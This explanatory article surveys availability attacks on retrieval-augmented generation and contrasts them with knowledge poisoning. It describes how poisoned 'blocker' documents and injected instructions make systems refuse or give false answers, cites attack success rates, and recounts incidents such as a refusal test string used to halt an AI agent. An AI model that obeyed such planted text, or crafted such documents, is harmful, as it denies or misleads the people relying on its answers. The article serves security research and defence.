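# Availability attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, and how they differ from knowledge poisoning

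## How a RAG system answers a question

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A RAG system first fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model then writes an answer from them. A language model on its own has only the information it learned in training, which stops at a cut-off date and is limited in specialist subjects. It also sometimes produces fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Fetching documents reduces all of these problems without retraining the model. Google's AI Overviews, Bing's AI search and Perplexity all use RAG.

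Attackers can also try to influence the answers through the fetched documents, because many collections accept text from people the operator does not know, such as Wikipedia editors or customers leaving reviews. A document added for this purpose is a poisoned document. In knowledge poisoning, the attacker wants the system to give a particular wrong answer. In an availability attack, the attacker wants it to give no answer, a useless answer, or an answer that takes far too much computation to produce. Both attacks work through the same retrieval and generation steps.

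### From question to answer

A RAG system has three parts. The knowledge base is the collection of documents. The retriever ranks those documents by relevance to the question and returns the best ones. The generator is the language model that writes the answer.

Take an imaginary island council with a knowledge base of five web pages. A visitor asks what time the last ferry leaves on Saturday.

Before anyone asks a question, an embedding model converts each page into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents the page's meaning. Pages on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The system stores the embeddings so that it computes each one only once. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too, using either the same model or a second model trained alongside it.

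The retriever then scores every page against the question. In the notation that Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) use in *PoisonedRAG*, a study of knowledge poisoning, the score of document T_i for question Q is

S(Q, T_i) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))

where f_Q and f_T are the embedding models for questions and for documents. Sim is usually the dot product of the two lists (multiply them number by number and add up the results) or the cosine of the angle between them. If embeddings had only two numbers, with the question at (0.6, 0.8) and the ferry timetable at (0.8, 0.6), the dot product would be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Both lists happen to have length one as vectors, so the cosine is 0.96 as well. When lengths differ the two measures diverge, because a longer vector can raise the dot product and leaves the cosine alone. The choice matters for security. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking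 Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found retrieval by dot product particularly vulnerable, and they put this down to the extra room it gives an attacker to push a score up.

Suppose the five pages score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Page | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Ferry timetable, with the last Saturday boat at 21:30 | 0.96 |
| Ferry ticket prices | 0.81 |
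| Weekend parking at the harbour | 0.67 |
| History of the lighthouse | 0.35 |
| Recipe for fish soup | 0.12 |

The retriever passes on the k highest-ranked documents, called the top-k. Most experiments on RAG attacks use k = 5. In this example k = 3, and the documents are the timetable, the prices and the parking page. The system puts the three pages and the question into a single prompt, under the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the generator writes that the last ferry leaves at 21:30.

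Only one of the three pages held the answer, which is normal. The score measures only how closely a page's subject matches the question's, and no step checked whether a page was true or who wrote it.

### When "I don't know" is the right answer

Suppose the visitor asks whether dogs travel free, and no page mentions dogs. The retriever still returns three pages, because a plain top-k rule takes the highest-ranked pages even if none are relevant. If the generator answered anyway, it would be guessing, which operators adopt RAG largely to prevent. So they often instruct it to reply that the documents don't contain enough information.

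In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) instructed their test systems to use only the supplied documents and to reply "I don't know" if these were not enough. Before any attack, the systems left between 7% and 51% of questions unanswered, depending on the language model, retriever and question set. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and the figures do not separate justified non-answers from needless ones. Even so, missing answers were common in these systems, which helps an attacker who wants to suppress an answer. Shafran and colleagues point out that a refusal, unlike a wrong answer, gives the user no claim to check against the facts.

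### What a poisoned document has to do

Let an attacker add a sixth page to the council's site. Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that such a page must meet.

The retrieval condition is that the attacker's page reaches the top-k for the targeted question. Here it needs a score above 0.67, the score of the parking page in third place. If this sixth page scores 0.85, it replaces the parking page, and the generator receives it with the timetable and the price list. The generation condition is that the page, once in the prompt, sways the generator towards the response the attacker wants. It has to outweigh the timetable, which still gives the correct time, and any other documents in the remaining k − 1 places. In the usual setting, the attacker cannot edit or delete those documents.

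Zou and colleagues described these conditions for attacks that aim to produce wrong answers, but the conditions apply whatever response the attacker wants. A page meant to produce a refusal must also reach the generator and then determine its response.

The two conditions can conflict. A page containing only the visitor's question would be extremely similar to the question but would contain nothing to change the generator's answer. Zou and colleagues tested this case, among others, by adding five documents per question to a system that retrieved five. On the Natural Questions benchmark, bare copies of the question filled all five places but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Text optimised only to steer the language model almost never reached the top five and succeeded 2% of the time. Documents built to meet both conditions succeeded 97% of the time.

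A more worrying intermediate case in the same experiment used plain false passages, with nothing added to help retrieval. On Natural Questions, these passages took about half of the five places, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, another benchmark, they took nearly every place, and the attack succeeded on every question. So a passage about the right subject often gets retrieved without special effort.

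These figures probably make the generation condition look easier to meet than it is. The attacker added five documents and the prompt had room for five, so poisoned text filled almost the whole prompt and little remained to contradict it. Shafran and colleagues allow their attacker one document alongside four clean ones.

A document's content can also matter more than whether it ranks first or third. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several knowledge poisoning methods, using one poisoned document per question. With the PoisonedRAG method, a poisoned document ranked first for 90% of the Natural Questions sample, but the attack succeeded on only 32% of questions against the model Llama 3 8B. With ToxicRAG's own method, a poisoned document ranked first for 47%, and the attack succeeded on 88%. These results come from single runs on a very small collection, but the gap is wide.

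*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) does not require both conditions for success; it counts a poisoning attack as successful once the retriever returns a poisoned document. By that definition, the bare copies of the question succeeded completely, so it is too weak for comparing attacks by their effect on answers.

### Documents that command and documents that assert

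A poisoned document can influence the generator by giving it instructions or by presenting claims as fact. The first method is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in text that the system will retrieve, and the model follows them as if they came from the operator or the user. The method is indirect because the attacker never prompts the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that instructions on a web page could affect Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page, even if the text was invisible to the person browsing.

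NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says many security flaws in language model applications arise because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs commands that someone has typed into a form field. In the ferry example, the system prompt, the question and the three pages all arrive as one stretch of text, and nothing reliably marks the pages as material to read rather than instructions to follow.

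A page that only states, falsely, that the last ferry leaves at 18:00 contains no instruction. The generator uses the claim as evidence, as a RAG system is designed to do.

Shafran and colleagues treat all RAG poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection, and NIST lists PoisonedRAG under that heading, whereas Lu and colleagues distinguish false assertions from injected instructions. Lu and colleagues' narrower usage is more helpful because training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text does not train it to ignore statements of fact.

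Neither instructions nor false assertions are consistently more effective. On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues got the attacker's answer on 62% of questions with instructions and 97% with false assertions. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of both attacks that exploit the retriever's internals, and got 97% with instructions and 64% with false assertions.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language model applications for the third year in a row, although recorded incidents remain relatively few. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* notes that the new list also has an entry for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which reflects the growing use of RAG.

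An attacker who controls a retrieved document may want to steal data, falsify an answer or shut the service down. Computer security classifies such harms by three classic properties, which NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* set out for US government agencies in 2004. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see information. Integrity means nobody improperly alters or destroys it. Availability means authorised people can use it promptly and reliably.

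### Benchmarks and the attack success rate

Most studies of RAG attacks use the same three sets of questions, each with its own collection of texts. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, paired with about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. One of them is how many seasons of the series *Goliath* there are on Amazon. HotpotQA has about 5.2 million texts, also from Wikipedia, and answering its questions requires combining facts from two articles. MS-MARCO uses real Bing queries, with about 8.8 million texts from web pages. Researchers rarely attack every question. Zou et al. and Shafran et al. each sampled 100 per set.

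A study that uses a well-known benchmark may index only a small part of it. Lu and colleagues state that they indexed only the passages labelled as relevant to their 100 sampled questions, which left between 115 and 127 clean passages for Natural Questions. They then added 100 poisoned documents, one per question, so nearly half the collection was poisoned. Unsurprisingly, every question retrieved at least one poisoned document.

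Natural Questions has barely more than one labelled passage per question, so only one of the k − 1 clean documents in the prompt may hold the answer. Many real collections repeat their important facts. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by expanding the benchmarks with texts that support the correct answer. On the medium-sized expansion of Natural Questions, the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11%. The success rate of an attack that used injected instructions to cause refusals fell from 85% to 3%. Results on the original benchmarks may therefore overstate the danger to collections that repeat the relevant facts.

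The usual measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the attack achieves its aim:

ASR = (targeted questions on which the attack succeeds) / (targeted questions)

Each study has to decide what counts as a successful attack. When the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, Zou and colleagues count the attack as successful if the response contains that answer's text. This could wrongly count a response that mentions the false answer only to reject it, so they also judged the responses by hand. Against GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the success rate was 97% by text matching and 92% by human judgment.

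A refusal is harder to detect because a model can word it in many ways. Shafran and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to judge whether each response answered its question, and also searched for the phrase "I don't know". They checked more than a hundred responses by hand and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on over 90% of them.

They also leave out questions that the system failed to answer before the attack. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions before an attacker adds documents, and 30 of those 60 afterward. By their rule, the ASR is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Counting every unanswered question as a success would give 70% for the same attack.

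## Wrong answers and missing answers: the two aims defined

Zou and colleagues published PoisonedRAG in 2024, and other researchers have since compared their attacks with it. Some of those researchers wanted systems to refuse to answer rather than give wrong answers, so PoisonedRAG is a useful starting point for both aims.

### Knowledge poisoning, from five documents to one

The attacker begins by choosing a target question and a target answer. On the island council's site, the question might be what time the last ferry leaves on Saturday, and the target answer 18:00, when the true time is 21:30. Zou and colleagues let the attacker choose M such pairs and add N documents for each. The attacker then looks for the set of poisoned documents, Γ, that maximises

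(1/M) Σ I[ LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ]

D is the clean knowledge base, and D ∪ Γ is that knowledge base with the poisoned documents added. E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ) is the set of top-k documents retrieved for question Q_i, and R_i is the target answer. I[...] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

An attacker who cannot see or query the language model cannot directly maximise this. Zou and colleagues therefore build each document from two parts, one to meet the generation condition and one to meet the retrieval condition.

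The first part contains the false claim. GPT-4 writes a passage of about 30 words that supports the target answer, and the attacker gives a model the question with that passage as its only context. If the model doesn't return the target answer, GPT-4 writes another passage, up to a limit of 50. On average, it needed between one and three passages. The idea is that a passage that produces the target answer on its own is more likely to produce it when other documents are present.

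The second part gets the document retrieved. An attacker who cannot see inside the retriever (the black-box setting) puts the target question at the front, because no text resembles a question more than the question itself. An attacker who can see inside it (the white-box setting) can start from the question and swap words to raise the similarity score. The swapping took about 26 seconds per document, and with PaLM 2 the black-box version did as well or slightly better on all three benchmarks.

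The 97% success rate on Natural Questions, with five documents per question and PaLM 2 as the generator, was typical. Under the same conditions, the black-box attack succeeded on 99% of HotpotQA questions and 91% of MS-MARCO questions. Success rates ranged from 88% to 98% across seven other models. The attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, about eight times the size of the usual Natural Questions collection.

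Zou and colleagues found two causes for the failures. Sometimes the prompt included a clean document with the correct answer. In other cases, the poisoned document itself contained the correct answer. For example, a passage meant to establish a false name for a chemical ion also mentioned the usual name, and the model answered with that.

The success rates depend heavily on how much of the prompt is poisoned. Zou and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents among the five that the generator received:

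| Poisoned documents out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single document worked about half the time, which left room for better single-document attacks. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that an attacker who must plant more false documents than there are true ones needs a lot of resources and is more likely to be detected. The first author, Baolei Zhang, also led the benchmark study in which repeated facts weakened these attacks. The team checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five, so PoisonedRAG's five documents outnumber the relevant ones.

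CorruptRAG adds one document per question. This document mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated, and presents the target answer as the current one, whereas PoisonedRAG sometimes failed because it mentioned the correct answer by accident. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, which is usually easy to get by asking the system. In a second version, a language model rewrites these claims as a connected passage so that the falsehood also affects related questions. Across three benchmarks and four GPT models, the two versions succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, compared with 52% to 83% for black-box PoisonedRAG when limited to one document.

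ToxicRAG, which Lu and colleagues published in 2026, presents the dismissal as a story. Its document first presents the accepted answer as once correct, then describes made-up events that overturned it, and then names several authorities that supposedly endorse the new answer. A false ferry page on this pattern would say that the last boat used to leave at 21:30, describe a safety review that ended late sailings, and cite the harbour office and the coastguard. The attacker uses a surrogate, a model under their control, to check whether the page produces the target answer, and can revise the page up to twice. The revisions added fairly little, since the first draft already accounted for much of the effect.

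ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO questions, depending on the model. In the same comparison, one-document PoisonedRAG reached only 22% to 46%, and CorruptRAG reached 28% to 77%, far below the figures in its own paper. The exact ranking is not very reliable, because Lu and colleagues used small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) and small collections, and the competing attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. In both papers, a document that explains away the correct answer usually works better than one that only contradicts it.

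### The two definitions

Zou and colleagues call the target answer "arbitrary", and their formula doesn't require it to be false. In their experiments, however, GPT-4 proposed target answers that differed from the correct ones, and the researchers checked them by hand. A definition of knowledge poisoning should state that the target answer is false. The attack succeeds on a question if the poisoned system gives the false answer that the attacker chose beforehand.

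Lu and colleagues also require that the clean system did not already give the target answer. This requirement is sensible but probably changes few results, because a system rarely gives the attacker's chosen false answer by accident.

Shafran and colleagues gave the name jamming to denial of service by a blocker document, a poisoned document that stops the system from answering a question it could answer before. Jamming succeeds if the clean system answered the question, rightly or wrongly, and the poisoned system does not. The comparison with the clean system matters more for jamming than for knowledge poisoning, because RAG systems leave many questions unanswered before any attack. The figure was 43% of HotpotQA questions in an experiment in *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025).

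Applied to the ferry question, where the true time is 21:30 and the attacker's false time is 18:00, the definitions give these results:

| Clean system's response | Poisoned system's response | Which attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30 | 18:00 | Knowledge poisoning |
| No answer | 18:00 | Knowledge poisoning |
| 21:30 | No answer | Jamming |
| 20:00 (wrong) | No answer | Jamming |
| No answer | No answer | Neither |
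| 21:30 | 19:00 | Neither |

In the last row the attacker has done damage, but neither success rate would count it, because the system did answer and 19:00 is a false answer that nobody chose.

Jamming is only one kind of availability attack. Others can make a system useless by causing it to give evasive answers, or too expensive to run by causing it to give overlong ones.

### Is a refusal just another target answer?

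If the attacker can choose any target answer, they can choose "I don't know". An availability attack that aims to cause refusals would then be knowledge poisoning with an unusual target, and the second definition would be unnecessary.

The formal literature gives this argument some support. In RAG Security Bench, their 2025 benchmark of poisoning attacks, Zhang and colleagues define both attacks with essentially the formula above, changing only the target. The target is a separate answer a_i for each question in wrong-answer attacks, and a single refusal a for every question in denial of service. Shafran and colleagues also point out that an attacker could use PoisonedRAG for jamming by choosing a refusal as the target response.

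One objection is that a refusal can be worded in many ways. Shafran and colleagues optimised some of their blocker documents towards a particular refusal, but counted any failure to answer as a success. This was sensible, because a system can refuse without producing anything close to the target. When asked how many seasons of *Goliath* there are on Amazon, the jammed system replied at length that its documents covered the show's production and release but not the number of seasons. The embedding of this reply had a cosine similarity of 0.34 to the target refusal and 0.78 to the clean answer. It was perhaps closer to the clean answer because both were about the same television series. Over the whole experiment, neither similarity score nor any linear combination of the two reliably separated jammed questions from unjammed ones.

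A defender of the argument can repair the formula by replacing the single refusal with a set of refusals. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if its document is retrieved and the response belongs to such a set. Knowledge poisoning also requires a set, since "18:00", "6 pm" and "six in the evening" are all the same wrong answer.

The repair works, but every member of the ferry set makes the same claim about the ferry, whereas refusals have in common only that they don't answer the question. This also makes refusals harder to detect.

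A second objection is that the generator must select one specific time over another to answer 18:00, but it can refuse without using any rival fact about the ferry. Shafran and colleagues tried to induce refusals for three reasons: the documents lack the information, an answer might be harmful, or an answer might be false or misleading. None of these supplies a departure time. A refusal can rest on a false premise, such as that the timetable is missing, but the attacker doesn't depend on any particular one.

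These objections would matter little if a method that is good at causing wrong answers were equally good at causing refusals. Three groups have tested this by giving PoisonedRAG a refusal as its target answer.

Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write one blocker document per question, following PoisonedRAG's approach. Against six models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, success rates ranged from 1% to 53%. In all 24 combinations of model, retriever and benchmark they tested, aiming for a refusal based on missing information worked best or tied for best. This is plausible because a short factual passage can more easily suggest that a detail is unknown than make a harmless question look dangerous. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 as the writer, the success rate fell by half on average. In the paper's examples, Claude wrote an ordinary description of the subject, which did not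 block an answer. GPT-4 sometimes declined to write a blocker document at all.

Suo and colleagues also used one document per question. The retargeted attack made GPT-4 refuse only 1.6% of the questions it had previously answered on HotpotQA, and 3.6% and 2.0% on the other two benchmarks. Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, refused 75% on HotpotQA.

Li and colleagues kept PoisonedRAG's original five documents per question and tested newer models. GPT-5.2 refused 42.8% of Natural Questions, 43.1% of HotpotQA questions and 29.4% of MS-MARCO questions. Across the nine models, refusal rates ranged from 24% to 57%.

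The 1.6% and 42.8% results come from tests with different models and different numbers of poisoned documents, so they don't show that newer models are easier to silence. With one poisoned document, the prompt may still contain four clean ones, whereas five poisoned documents can fill it. Suo and colleagues' results range from 1.6% to 75% on the same benchmark, depending only on the model. The two figures also come from different benchmarks, but this matters little, because both papers report both benchmarks and the gap is just as wide when the benchmark is the same.

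The two groups also chose their questions differently. Suo and colleagues attacked all 4,232 HotpotQA questions that their system had answered, while Li and colleagues sampled 200 questions per benchmark and excluded those that each model had failed to answer. The groups may also have detected refusals differently. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a judge and counted abstentions as well as explicit refusals. Suo and colleagues attribute some of their own attack's low scores to variation in the output, and say closer analysis showed that the models were still returning denial-of-service responses. If so, their count may have missed some refusals. Both groups used PoisonedRAG as a baseline for their own attacks, so they had little reason to tune it.

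Comparisons within a single study are safer. In Li and colleagues' HotpotQA test, the retriever returned PoisonedRAG's documents for every question, but GPT-5.2 still answered more than half of the questions, so the attack's weakness was in generation. The number of documents cannot fully explain this weakness. Li and colleagues also retargeted AuthChain, a wrong-answer attack that builds a chain of false evidence and authority into one document. Its single document caused refusals on 58.5% of HotpotQA questions, more than PoisonedRAG's five documents did, although AuthChain did worse than PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions.

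No study in this group cleanly measures how much harder it is to get a refusal than a wrong answer. The nearest available figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG experiments, where one PoisonedRAG document got GPT-4 Turbo to give the chosen wrong answer on 77% of HotpotQA questions. Suo and colleagues got refusals on 1.6%, using an earlier version of GPT-4 and a different set of questions. Those differences surely explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

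A likely reason is that a claim of absence is easy to refute. If one page gives 18:00 and another gives 21:30, the generator has to decide which to trust. But if one page says the time is unavailable and another gives it as 21:30, a sensible reader would use the second page, because it contradicts the first and supplies what the visitor wanted. PoisonedRAG's test of each passage doesn't guard against this, because the model reads the passage with no timetable beside it.

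So the argument holds for notation, since one formula can describe both attacks if it uses a set of refusals as the target and includes a check on the clean system's response. This doesn't show that the attacks are equally difficult, or that a result for one predicts a result for the other. On the evidence so far, a method designed to plant facts is a mediocre way to cause refusals.

### Hard cases

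Some attacks fit both definitions, or fit one of them awkwardly.

Suppose the false page says that the council does not publish Saturday ferry times, and the system repeats this to the visitor. The visitor gets no departure time, so the jam succeeds. But the visitor also gets a false statement written by the attacker, which looks like knowledge poisoning. This is common in practice. Suo and colleagues asked GPT-4 for documents that would lead to a refusal, and the examples they print claim that the relevant details are undisclosed or unavailable.

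Shafran and colleagues describe refusals as neither correct nor incorrect. A refusal gives no departure time that could be right or wrong, but the reason given for refusing can be false. For example, a system may respond that its documents contain no timetable when the timetable is in its prompt.

The best way to classify such cases is to ask whether the attacker needs that particular falsehood. If any other non-answer would have worked as well, it is an availability attack. If the attacker wants people to believe that the council keeps its timetable secret, perhaps to embarrass it, that claim is the target answer and the attack is knowledge poisoning. The wording of the question can also settle the matter. If a visitor asks whether the council publishes its ferry times, "no" is a complete but false answer, so the attack is knowledge poisoning.

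A refusal can also mislead without stating anything false about the subject. Shafran and colleagues imagine an employee who wants to suppress answers about customer complaints. A manager asks the company's system what complaints customers have made, and it replies that it has no information. This is strictly a missing answer, but the manager may well conclude that there were no complaints, as the employee hoped. A knowledge poisoning attack would produce the same belief by making the system say "there were no complaints".

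Both definitions classify the system's output, not what the reader concludes from it. Attacks can therefore be measured without surveying readers, but the label "availability" is little guide to whether anyone was deceived. A partial omission is harder still to classify. In another example from Shafran and colleagues, a business owner wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. If the summary appears without those reviews, the owner has succeeded, but neither definition covers the attack because the system has answered the question and may have stated nothing false.

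In the third case, a refusal replaces an answer that was already wrong. Say the council's site still carries an old timetable, and the clean system tells visitors that the last boat leaves at 22:15. An attacker jams the question, and the system now refuses to answer it. Visitors are arguably better off, because some would otherwise have missed the boat. Under Shafran and colleagues' definition, the attack is still a full success.

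Counting the removal of a wrong answer as a success is reasonable if the aim is to measure control, because the attacker set out to remove an answer and did so, perhaps without knowing that it was wrong. But the jamming rate is then not a measure of harm, and the difference could be considerable. Before any attack, Zou and colleagues' default system answered 70% of the sampled Natural Questions correctly, so as many as 30% may have had wrong answers that an attacker could jam. A researcher interested in harm should report separately how many correct answers were lost. Accuracy alone undercounts the attacker's control, because it does not change when a refusal replaces a wrong answer.

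Finally, a failed attempt at knowledge poisoning can still prevent the user from getting an answer. For example, if the attacker wants the answer to be 18:00, but the prompt contains one page with 18:00 and another with 21:30, the generator may reply that its sources disagree and it cannot answer. This result meets the test for successful jamming, even though the attacker did not intend it.

How often this happens is unknown. Zou and colleagues' system prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know", but in both kinds of failure they describe, the model gave the correct answer. In RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 11% on the expanded version of Natural Questions, but the system answered only 65% of questions correctly. On the remaining 24%, it gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. The poisoned documents seem to have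 done damage even where they failed to plant the target answer. Hard questions are an unlikely explanation, because accuracy stayed at 94% or higher under three refusal attacks that almost entirely failed on the same expanded benchmark. The published figures don't separate abstentions from other wrong answers, so some of that 24% may be accidental denial of service and some may be falsehoods the attacker didn't choose.

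Whether the accidental kind counts as an availability attack depends on whether it is classified by the attacker's aim or by its effect. Someone classifying attackers would call it a failed attempt to cause a wrong answer. For the council, the effect matters regardless of the aim, because a visitor asked about the last ferry and got no answer. Studies of knowledge poisoning could serve both purposes by recording refusals separately from other responses that don't give the target answer.

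## The threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model sets out an attacker's aims, knowledge and abilities. Studies of availability attacks make quite different assumptions about all three, so a success rate from one study may depend on access that the attacker in another study does not have.

### Why anyone would want silence

Most of the motives in the literature come from Shafran and colleagues, and most involve hiding something. Besides the business owner with bad reviews and the employee with complaints to hide, they mention people who want to keep their criminal records or bad press out of answers, and people who want to keep facts out of legal document review or regulatory compliance checks. A false answer could hide the same facts, but the attacker would have to invent one and hope that nobody checked it.

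Li and colleagues are more concerned with damage to the service. Refusals reduce users' trust and can directly affect decisions when people depend on an answer. An attacker with this aim, such as a competitor, may not care which facts go missing.

A website owner may also want RAG systems to fail on the site's content because the systems' operators copied it without permission. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, trained a small language model to write poisoned passages and tested it for this purpose. They built a homepage for a fictitious academic and put poisoned text in the page's code, where browsers don't display it. A RAG system could correctly answer 40 questions about the academic using the page without the poisoned text, but only 2 of them once the text was added.

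The protected page made the system give wrong answers, but this is an availability attack in its aim, because the owner has no use for any particular falsehood. The attack is rather self-defeating, since people who ask about the academic who owns the page now get false statements about them. A refusal would probably suit the owner better. The test is also an easy case for the attacker, who controls the main source on the subject and doesn't have to outweigh pages by other people.

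### Incidents outside the laboratory

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a blocker document stopping a deployed RAG system from answering. However, people have planted text to make AI systems stop working, in several cases using a test feature of Anthropic's Claude models.

Anthropic published a string of characters that made Claude refuse to continue, so developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists the document collections behind RAG systems among the places where an attacker could plant the string. If an application saved the conversation and resent it with each new request, every later request would also fail until someone removed the string. Anthropic had disabled this behaviour by May 2026.

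Before then, the blogger Aphyr, annoyed by spam from language models, added the string to every page of the blog. When someone then asked Claude about a page there, the chat paused. This is another example of the site owner's motive, but it happened outside a laboratory and produced a refusal instead of false answers.

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes a dispute in March 2026 between Wikipedia's editors and an AI agent that was writing articles against the site's rules. An editor posted the string where the agent would read it, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor tried the string again about a week later, but it had no effect, apparently because the agent's operator had changed its code. This wasn't RAG in the usual sense, because the agent loaded a Wikipedia page on a schedule and no retriever chose among documents. Still, the case shows that a member of the public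 could stop a working system by editing a page.

Malware authors have a more obvious reason to want refusals. The security company ESET found that a Russia-aligned group attacking a target in Ukraine had put text in a malicious script to trigger the safety guardrails of any language model inspecting it, hoping the model would stop before it reached the harmful code. Schneier (2026) covers a similar case in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, but notes that the trick threatens only scanners that give a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted; conventional detection rules still work.

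Google looked for planted instructions more systematically in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had the Gemini model classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. Some site owners told AI systems to stay away. One tried to lure them to a page that streams endless text, which could waste their resources or make them time out. Most attempts were crude. Detections in the malicious category, which covers data theft and destructive commands, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

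The Google scan is weak evidence about blocker documents in particular. A page that falsely says the council doesn't publish its ferry times contains no instruction, so a search for instruction-like phrases would miss it. The scan also left out most social media and could not reach companies' internal collections. Victims might not report a successful attack either, because a missing answer is easy to mistake for an ordinary fault. So blocker attacks may have happened without anyone recognising them, although nothing public shows that they have.

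### Levels of access

Every attacker in these studies can get at least one document into the knowledge base. Suo and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this by editing Wikipedia, posting on blogs, running a malicious website or bribing an insider. The attackers' other capabilities vary considerably.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies soft failures, which are fluent, on-topic responses that never commit to an answer. Its attacker, like Shafran and colleagues', can question the system and read the responses. Li and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues, assume the attacker can't do this and prepares the document on surrogate models instead.

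| What the attacker can do | What the attacker lacks | Who assumes this |
|---|---|---|
| Add documents only | Any view of the retriever, and any way to query the generator | Suo and colleagues and Zou and colleagues, in their black-box attacks |
| Add one document, edit it repeatedly and query the target system | The identity of the models, the value of k, and control over other documents | Shafran and colleagues |
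| Add one document per question and query the target system | Any view of the models' internals | Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues |
| Prepare a document on surrogates, then add it | Any contact with the target system beforehand | Li and colleagues; Hu and colleagues |
| Add documents, knowing the retriever's parameters and how it scores similarity | Any way to query the generator | Suo and colleagues and Zou and colleagues, in their white-box attacks |

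The rows are not ordered by attacker strength. Suo and colleagues' white-box attacker knows every parameter of the retriever but cannot query the system, whereas Shafran and colleagues' attacker can submit any query but doesn't know which retriever the system uses.

The most demanding assumption is probably that the attacker can edit the document repeatedly. In Shafran and colleagues' main attack, the attacker changes the document slightly, asks the target question, keeps whichever change moved the response closest to a refusal, and repeats. The attacker tries thousands of versions, and the system has to index each one before the attacker can learn from it. Shafran and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to systems that often re-index sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Even so, if a system re-indexed once a day, testing one version at a time would take years. They also assume that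 the model, the system prompt and k rarely change, and they leave attackers who can make only a few queries to future work.

Li and colleagues object that repeated probing increases the risk of detection and tunes the blocker document too closely to one model. Their attacker never sees the documents that will compete for places in the prompt, so a language model invents some, a few containing an answer and others only discussing the subject. The attacker then revises the blocker document until it ranks well against the invented documents and makes the surrogate model refuse to answer.

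Which assumption is realistic depends on who the attacker is. A restaurant owner can read the public AI summary of the restaurant's reviews, change something, and look again. An employee may be able both to add files to the company's system and to query it. A customer who leaves feedback can usually add text but not query the system. A company that hands over documents in a lawsuit is even more limited, because it can't query the other side's review system and probably gets only one chance to submit the files. A job applicant trying to hide a criminal record from an employer's screening tool is in a similar position. For these last two attackers, results that depend on repeated queries have little relevance, and the surrogate studies are a better guide.

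An attacker can plausibly have white-box access to a retriever. Contriever, which several of these studies use, is openly available, so an attacker who learns that a system runs it can download the same model. It is less plausible that the attacker also knows the generator's internals. Shafran and colleagues criticise an attack by Chaudhari and colleagues for requiring white-box access to both, which they say rules out many realistic situations.

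Hu and colleagues point out that attackers also usually don't know how the system will split their document. Real systems split long documents into chunks, often of a hundred or so words, and retrieve the chunks separately. A split in the wrong place can separate the part of a poisoned passage that gets it retrieved from the part that influences the generator. Benchmark texts are often too short to need splitting, so earlier studies rarely encountered this problem. Hu and colleagues trained their model on passages split at random points, rewarding it when at least one of the two pieces still worked.

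### Does the attacker know the question?

Shafran and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's question word for word. The attacker copies the question into the document, as black-box PoisonedRAG does, and then tunes the rest of the document against the system's responses to that question.

One experiment tested the effect of wording by having GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each of 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in five ways. This kind of document had jammed 32% to 72% of the questions in their original wording, depending on the model and the type of refusal, but it jammed only 2% to 16% of the rewritten ones. Most of the loss came after retrieval, when the document reached the generator but no longer stopped it from answering. In all but one of the 18 configurations, the retriever still returned the document for 59% to 79% of the rewritten questions.

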